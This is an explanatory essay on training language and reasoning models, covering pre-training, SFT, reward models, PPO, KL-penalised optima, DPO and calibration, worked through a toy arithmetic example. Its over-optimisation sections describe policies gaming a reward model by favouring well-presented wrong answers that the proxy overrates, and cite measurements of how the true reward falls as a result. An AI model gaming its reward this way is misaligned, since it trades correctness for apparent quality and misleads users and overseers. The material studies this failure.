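# How reasoning models are trained: pre-training, human feedback, verifiable rewards and test-time computation

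## Background: language models and pre-training, to 2021

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers by running the network over very large collections of writing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long passage of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, made reasoning models widely known.

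Developers make reasoning models in stages. The earliest and largest stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text from the web, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Later stages use example answers, human judgements and tasks that a program can mark. They all start from the pre-trained weights and change the probabilities that the network gives to possible continuations of a text.

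### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed list. Developers often build the list by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran this procedure on bytes for OpenAI's GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Because only 256 different bytes exist, the list could start small and still cover every possible string. The final list had 50,257 entries. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token.

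Take a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole text into a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The rule is exact for any distribution over texts, so a program that can supply every next-token probability also determines the probability of every text. These probabilities are hard to estimate when the context is long. The n-gram models that Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM used for speech recognition in the 1970s based each prediction on only the last few words. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, takes in a much longer stretch (up to 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and 2,048 in GPT-3) and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

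To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again, repeating until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these become about 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the more likely token approaches one.

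### Cross-entropy and the two directions of KL divergence

During pre-training, a program feeds the network passages from the corpus of collected text. At each position, the program records a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write the same objective with the sign reversed, as an expected sum of log-probabilities that training should maximize.

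This simple procedure has a precise target. Let p be the distribution from which the texts come and q the distribution that the model defines. Averaged over many texts, the loss per text approaches a quantity called the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = − Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σₓ p(x) log p(x) gives

H(p, q) = − Σₓ p(x) log p(x) + Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how inherently unpredictable the text is. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same distribution. Because H(p) does not depend on the weights, any change to them that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a sufficiently flexible network would match the distribution of its training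 text exactly.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and much of what happens in later stages turns on which distribution stands first. Suppose that in some corpus the words "The coin landed" continue with "heads" or "tails" equally often and now and then with "on its edge". Compare two poor models of that corpus:

| Continuation | Text (p) | Even model | One-sided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.98 |
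| tails | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| on its edge | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL, KL(p ‖ q) | | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p) | | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the corpus, so it is large for the one-sided model, which gives almost no probability to a continuation that makes up half the corpus. Reverse KL averages over the model's output and is larger for the even model, because a third of what that model produces is rare in the corpus. Forward KL therefore favours models that cover everything in the data, even if some of their output is implausible, whereas reverse KL can be low for a model that omits half the possibilities, as long as what it does produce is common in the data.

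Pre-training minimises the forward KL because samples of text are enough to estimate the cross-entropy. The reverse KL would require the true probability p(x) of each text x that the model writes, which nobody knows for natural language. When the comparison is between two models, this probability can be computed. The penalty in reinforcement learning is a reverse KL of this kind, with an earlier model π_ref in place of the data. Lambert's *Lecture 1* writes it as the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from the model π being trained.

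The forward KL also splits by position, as the probability does. It is a sum of divergences between next-token distributions, averaged over contexts from the corpus, so a context that rarely occurs there contributes almost nothing. If after a few hundred tokens a model's own output has drifted into text no human would have written, the pre-training loss has barely constrained what the model generates next.

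### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The text came from about 8 million pages that Reddit users had shared in links that received some approval from other users. Surprisingly, the model could do tasks for which nobody had trained it. Given a passage and questions about it, GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a reading test that measures overlap with reference answers on a scale to 100. That score equalled or beat those of three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 examples.

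Radford and colleagues argued that next-token prediction might be enough to learn supervised tasks. A task such as translation can be written out as an instruction, an English sentence and a French sentence. Training on that task means minimising the next-token loss on the French part only. Pre-training minimises the same loss on all of the text, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss everywhere would also have reached it on the French part. Some web text contains translations by accident, and they found passages in the corpus where a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. The argument assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible loss, and GPT-2 was far from it. Its loss on unseen text was still falling when training stopped.

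GPT-2's mistakes on the LAMBADA test show that it had learned to continue text. The test consists of passages with the final word removed, and GPT-2 supplied the right word 52.66% of the time. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were valid continuations of the sentence but did not end it. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the missing word was the last. A crude filter that blocked common continuation words raised the score to 63.24%.

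GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training. Brown and colleagues specified each task only in the prompt and did not update the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt usually included 10 to 100. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with examples written as fill-in-the-blank sentences. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot, ahead of systems that were fine-tuned for the quiz and also could not look up answers.

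GPT-3 was less reliable at arithmetic. Asked in plain English to multiply two two-digit numbers, it was right 19.8% of the time with no examples, 27.4% with one and 29.2% with several, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored less than 10% even with several. Memorization seems a poor explanation for the correct answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, and many of the wrong answers contained mistakes people make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. The researchers left open whether examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or only help it recognize one from training, and suspected that the answer varies by task.

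### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it simply continues the text it is given. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base as an example. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as if filling in a list. A version of the same model with further training gives Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening sentence of a news story, it often continued it as if it were a tweet and wrote the replies. They fixed this by placing three real articles before the headline.

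Many kinds of text can follow a question. On the web, "What is 17 × 24?" might precede an answer, a page of working, a wrong answer, or the next quiz question. The toy model below has only five possible responses to that prompt. Its numbers are made up, although the total for the correct answer (408) is close to GPT-3's score without examples.

| Response | Content | Probability under the base model |
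|---|---|---|
| A | 408, with working | 0.10 |
| B | 408, bare | 0.10 |
| C | 398, with working that contains a slip | 0.15 |
| D | 418, bare | 0.25 |
| E | Another quiz question | 0.40 |

In a real model, each letter would stand for a large set of wordings, and the probability of each wording would be a product of dozens of token probabilities. The most likely response here gives no answer. Among the responses that do give a number, the most common number is 418, which is wrong. The right answer has a total probability of 0.20, and half of that comes from responses with sound working. Each later stage of training can be seen as moving probability among these five rows.

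### Describing a model formally

Characterising a model formally means stating which distribution, function or objective it realises, then deriving its behaviour from that statement. For example, a pocket calculator realises multiplication on numbers up to a certain length, so it will give 408 for 17 × 24 whatever its circuits look like. In 2021, the accepted statement for language models was that they estimate the distribution of text. Radford and colleagues called language modelling "unsupervised distribution estimation", and Brown and colleagues wrote that generative models "are trained to match the distribution of content generated by humans".

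Such a model should continue a prompt in whatever genre the prompt most resembles, which fits the tweets and the LAMBADA errors. It should also repeat common mistakes about as often as people make them. If the five probabilities in the toy model exactly match how often such continuations occur in the corpus, the base model has the lowest cross-entropy that any model can have on this prompt, 1.46 with natural logarithms. A model that puts 0.96 on response A and 0.01 on each of the others is a far better calculator, but its cross-entropy is 4.15. Pre-training would adjust its weights to make the quiz questions and the wrong sums more probable again. Estimating how often each reply follows a question differs from predicting the correct reply, and some later writers go further and describe the base model as a simulator of whoever might have written the text.

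This description is imprecise, partly because the developers choose the "distribution of text". Filtered web pages made up 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens that OpenAI had collected for GPT-3, about 82%, but Brown and colleagues gave them a weight of only 60% in training and showed the model some smaller sources, such as Wikipedia, about three times over. The p that GPT-3 approximates is that weighted mixture. A harder problem is that most prompts never occur in the corpus. If no page contains "What is 17 × 24?", the corpus has no frequencies for its continuations, and the model's five probabilities come from how the network generalises from other questions and other sums. The objective defines what a perfect model would do only on contexts that the data cover. Explaining what a model does on other contexts also requires facts about networks and optimisation.

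### Repeated samples and pass@k

Because a language model's output is a random draw, a single attempt gives a poor picture of what the distribution contains. OpenAI remarked at the launch of GPT-2 that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and that on familiar topics about half of them were reasonable. The standard measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability s, then

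pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

In the toy model, s is 0.20 because a checker that reads only the final number accepts both A and B. Pass@1 is therefore 0.20, and pass@10 is 0.89.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, brought the measure into wide use. They fine-tuned GPT models on Python code from GitHub, called the result Codex, and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote by hand so that the solutions would not already be on GitHub. A response counted as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests, which averaged 7.7 per problem. The largest Codex, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

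In practice s is unknown, and plugging an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. The curve 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ bends downwards, so when errors in the estimate average out to zero, the errors in pass@k do not, and the result comes out too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

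where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include none of the correct ones. With 10 samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, this gives 0.50, and the plug-in formula gives 0.41. The final score is the average over all problems.

That average can hide large differences between problems. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even on the hardest, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 independent samples is correct. Pass@k also depends on sampling settings such as temperature. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples help when only one has to be right.

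It also assumes that someone can recognise the correct sample. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct stand-alone functions. It solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, and 77.5% when unit tests were used to select from 100 samples. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability per token instead gave 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra samples therefore depended on the tests, which users usually do not have.

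### Mid-training and today's order of stages

Developers have since added a stage called mid-training between pre-training and the later stages. It keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more selective data mixture with much more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term seems to have first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024, and notes that it has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and the final training on a target dataset, with some general text kept in the mix. This phase is typically shorter than pre-training and longer than the final training.

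Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, emphasise improving particular abilities, such as mathematics, coding and handling long documents, without weakening others. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, focus more on optimisation. Late in training, noisy web text improves the model less and less, and developers gain more from cleaner data combined with a falling learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a recent model for mathematics and search, went through three mid-training steps, with maximum text lengths of roughly 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Its developers added ordinary code, mathematics and reasoning data in the first step, and very long documents and records of multi-step tool use in the last. Replayed pre-training text fell from 13% to 9% of the mixture over the three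 steps.

Mid-training still minimises a forward KL divergence, and only the data distribution p changes. In the toy model, a corpus full of worked solutions should move probability from E towards A and C. Whether A gains on C depends on how many of the solutions are right and on what the network generalises from them. In current papers, the "base model" has often been through mid-training, so unlike GPT-3 it may have been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning before the experiment begins.

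Brown and colleagues had already written in 2020 that pure prediction would probably hit limits. The objective gives every token the same weight, whether or not it matters, and they thought that a useful assistant might be better described as taking actions towards a goal. They suggested learning the objective from humans, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own output. Both are now routine. Yang and colleagues describe the usual pipeline as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and then alignment, often by reinforcement learning; Lambert's lecture separates reinforcement learning on preferences from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. With mid-training added, the common order is this, although developers repeat and rearrange the later stages:

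| Stage | What the model trains on | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code | Log-probability of each actual next token |
| Mid-training | Selected mathematics, code, reasoning and long documents, with some general text | Log-probability of each actual next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example responses | Log-probability of each token in the example response |
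| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The model's own responses | Score from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons, less a KL penalty |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model's own responses to checkable tasks | Result from a verifier, a program that matches the answer or runs tests |
| Test-time computation | Nothing; the weights stay fixed while the model answers | None |

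From pre-training through supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the text, and minimising the forward KL moves the model towards a distribution p. In RLHF and RLVR, the model generates the text itself and typically receives one number as the reward for the whole response. Yang and colleagues describe this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is usually zero until the response ends. Because no corpus specifies the target distribution, it has to be derived from the reward and any penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

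## Instruction tuning and human feedback, 2022 to 2023

An assistant should not repeat all the mistakes in its training text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good assistant should know that people believe it, but should not state it as fact in half of its answers about the subject. Developers therefore need a way to select the behaviour they want from all the behaviour a model can imitate. In 2022 they settled on using examples written by people and human comparisons of model answers.

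OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training with human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, to write and rank responses. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models.

| Step | Prompts | What the labellers supplied | Result |
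|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | An example response to each prompt | A model that usually answers |
| Reward modelling | 33,000 | Rankings of four to nine responses per prompt | A network that scores responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing further | The final model |

Researchers had already used human comparisons to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and summarisers. InstructGPT extended the method to whatever customers asked for, and nearly half of their requests were for a piece of writing.

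### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on the labellers' example responses. The objective is the same as in pre-training, with these responses in place of web text. In the toy model of "What is 17 × 24?", it might change the probabilities like this:

| Response | Content | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 408, with working | 0.10 | 0.20 |
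| B | 408, bare | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | 398, with working that contains a slip | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| D | 418, bare | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| E | Another quiz question | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Response E nearly disappears, because labellers do not reply to a question with another question. The right answers rise from 0.20 to 0.35 in total, and the wrong ones from 0.40 to 0.60. Among responses that give a number, the correct share grows only from 33% to 37%. In this example, SFT has changed how often the model answers far more than how well it multiplies.

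Even at this stage, a model could please the labellers more while getting worse at predicting unseen examples. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the examples 16 times. After the first pass, its loss on unseen examples, the measure used in pre-training, began to get worse, but further passes still improved human ratings.

The choice of examples also mattered. FLAN and T0, two earlier collections, had turned public language-processing datasets into instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. They attributed this partly to public datasets favouring classification and question answering, which are easy to mark but made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

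### Reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y) and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

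Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it returns a single number instead of next-token probabilities. For each comparison between a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimises

− log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss is again a cross-entropy, but over two outcomes, the labeller's actual choice and its opposite. It depends only on differences between the scores for a prompt, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the loss.

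A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these into the data as separate items, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt together. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters because training at 175 billion could be unstable. It predicted the choices of labellers in its training group 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two training labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the model had little room to improve at predicting individual choices.

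Suppose that in the toy model the reward model gives A a score of 1, B 0.3, C 0.8, D 0.1 and E −1. Labellers like to see working and can easily miss the slip in C. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that they would prefer C to B 62% of the time, although C is wrong and B is right. The loss does not treat such a preference as an error, because the reward model is trained to predict what labellers choose.

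### The policy gradient and PPO

In the last step the model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The aim is to raise the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model, now called the policy, gives to response y. Nobody can add up this sum over every possible text. But because the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y)

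The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a program can estimate it from samples. The program draws some responses and adjusts the weights to make each one more probable in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient. The difference is called the advantage.

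In the toy example, the SFT model's average reward is 0.465. Responses A and C score above this average, and B, D and E score below it. A policy-gradient step therefore makes the wrong answer with working more likely and the right answer without working less likely.

InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for simulated robots and video games. Sampling is expensive, so PPO makes several updates from each batch of samples. The danger is that the policy moves far from the version that produced them. For each action, which in a language model is a token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between its new and old probabilities and maximises

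min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the estimated advantage, clip holds ρ within the given limits, and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The minimum ensures that changes in the wrong direction still count in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, Schulman and colleagues recorded an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any restraint. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from each point on and supplies the baseline; GRPO, a later variant, does without it.

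Clipping limits each update but not the total distance travelled over thousands of updates. For that, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π_SFT is the SFT model, which stays fixed as the reference, and β sets the strength of this reverse KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues had also tried a KL penalty in PPO, but that penalty measured the distance from the policy just before each update, so it would not have kept the policy near its starting point.

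### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of responses and GPT-3 in 41%. The preference comparisons measure how well responses suit the people asking, so a small model that follows an instruction will often be preferred to a large one that only continues the instruction's text. They do not show that the smaller model held as much knowledge as the larger one.

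The labellers who judged the model's outputs came from the same group that supplied its training data, so Ouyang and colleagues also hired new labellers who had supplied none. The new labellers' preferences were about the same. The model followed some instructions in other languages and about code, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. It still accepted false premises and gave long, hedged answers to simple questions.

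Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the PPO updates. The models they named InstructGPT were trained with this mixture, so their objective combined a reward, a reverse KL penalty and a next-token loss on web text, which is more complicated than the objective theorists usually analyse.

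### The optimum of the penalised objective

Without the pre-training term, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and write the objective as

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution because it need not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

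π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy appears only in the last term, so J is highest when that KL divergence is zero and π equals π\*. Training with a reward model and a KL penalty thus has a target distribution after all, and other post-training stages have targets of related kinds. With β = 0.5, the toy model gives:

| Response | SFT probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimum |
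|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, with working | 0.20 | 1.0 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.41 |
| B: right, bare | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.273 | 0.08 |
| C: wrong, with working | 0.30 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 1.486 | 0.41 |
| D: wrong, bare | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.366 | 0.10 |
| E: another question | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The products sum to Z = 3.61. C, the well-presented wrong answer, ends up as likely as the well-presented right one, because its larger share under SFT offsets its slightly lower reward. The chance of a right answer still rises from 0.35 to about 0.49.

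In the formula, β controls how far the optimum moves from the SFT model. At β = 0.1, the optimum puts 0.83 on A and 0.17 on C, and at very large β it hardly differs from the SFT model. For any β above zero, a response with zero probability under the SFT model also has zero probability at the optimum.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, asked why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it among several if they tie. In the toy model, the policy would always produce A. Given a request such as "write me a poem", it would produce the same poem every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite earlier experiments in translation, story generation, dialogue and other tasks where training on reward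 alone made text less fluent or less varied.

Collapse would still be the optimum even if the algorithm had tried every possible response and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one might want only the single best output, but they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

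With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. The equation for J shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to that posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, and use it to fit a manageable distribution to a posterior that they can write down but cannot easily sample from.

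This view separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a model never to swear can define the target as the model's original distribution over responses, with those that contain swearing removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Fine-tuning can approximate that target, but so can a program that discards any response with a swear word and samples again, without changing the model's weights. If the system then behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the method failed to reach it, and the two problems need different fixes.

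Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence penalty, while a method that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning gets comparable results by minimising a forward KL divergence to a similar target. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success.

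The algebra is exact, but the analogy with Bayesian updating is loose. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the data and the statistical model determine how far to move from the prior, whereas in RLHF the developer picks β. A reward model's score is also not the measured probability of any observation. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

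### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy π that is in training turns the reward-model loss into the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

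− log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This step holds for the toy numbers. The optimum multiplies the SFT probability of A by about 2.05 and that of C by about 1.37. Half the difference between the logarithms of these factors is 0.2, which is the difference between the rewards of 1 and 0.8.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest when the policy, relative to the reference model, favours the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no sampling during training.

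DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data to determine the rewards. But a real dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt. DPO's loss includes only the probabilities of those responses, so it doesn't directly limit how the probabilities of other responses change. PPO's penalty, by contrast, applies to responses sampled from the current policy.

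### Over-optimising a reward model

The optimum π\* is only as good as the reward. Suppose the reward model in the toy example overrates the wrong answer C slightly more, at 1.1, and everything else stays the same. Lowering β then has this effect:

| β | Average reward at the optimum | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no further training | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
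| 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

At first the policy gains by moving away from D and E, which the reward model correctly scores low. After that, most of the reward still available is in C.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold reward, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

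With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and tested it successfully at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and a smaller decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

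Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline, so Gao and colleagues infer that other kinds of error contribute. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold reward would still keep rising with the proxy score. In the toy model, the error occurs in a particular kind of response that the policy can learn to produce.

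Their result on the KL penalty weakens the Bayesian argument that the penalty accounts for the success of RLHF. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. They left the penalty out of their other reinforcement-learning runs. A run without it would collapse if it reached its optimum, but developers can stop long before that. The formula for the optimum still holds, but a run that stops early may be far from it.

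DPO also over-optimises, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer responses did not remove the decline in quality.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of comparison data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). They start from a simple model in which each response's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected best of N draws grows only as √(2 log N). Separately,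 no policy can gain more than √(2K) within the KL budget, however much comparison data there is.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, and that going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 41%. The theory treats responses as unrelated, but a good reward model learns general features that apply to responses nobody has compared. The gold standard was a model, as in the earlier study, so neither experiment includes the inconsistencies and blind spots of real people.

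### Calibration after human feedback

A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contains the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. 1Cademy's *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment* reports that the calibration error grew substantially after post-training with PPO.

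The formula for the optimum suggests why. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of yes-or-no questions apart, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model says "yes" with probability 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". The best policy then says "yes" with probability 0.84 at β = 0.5, and always says "yes" as β approaches zero. The model's probabilities now reflect which answer has the higher average reward, although training has given it no new information about the questions.

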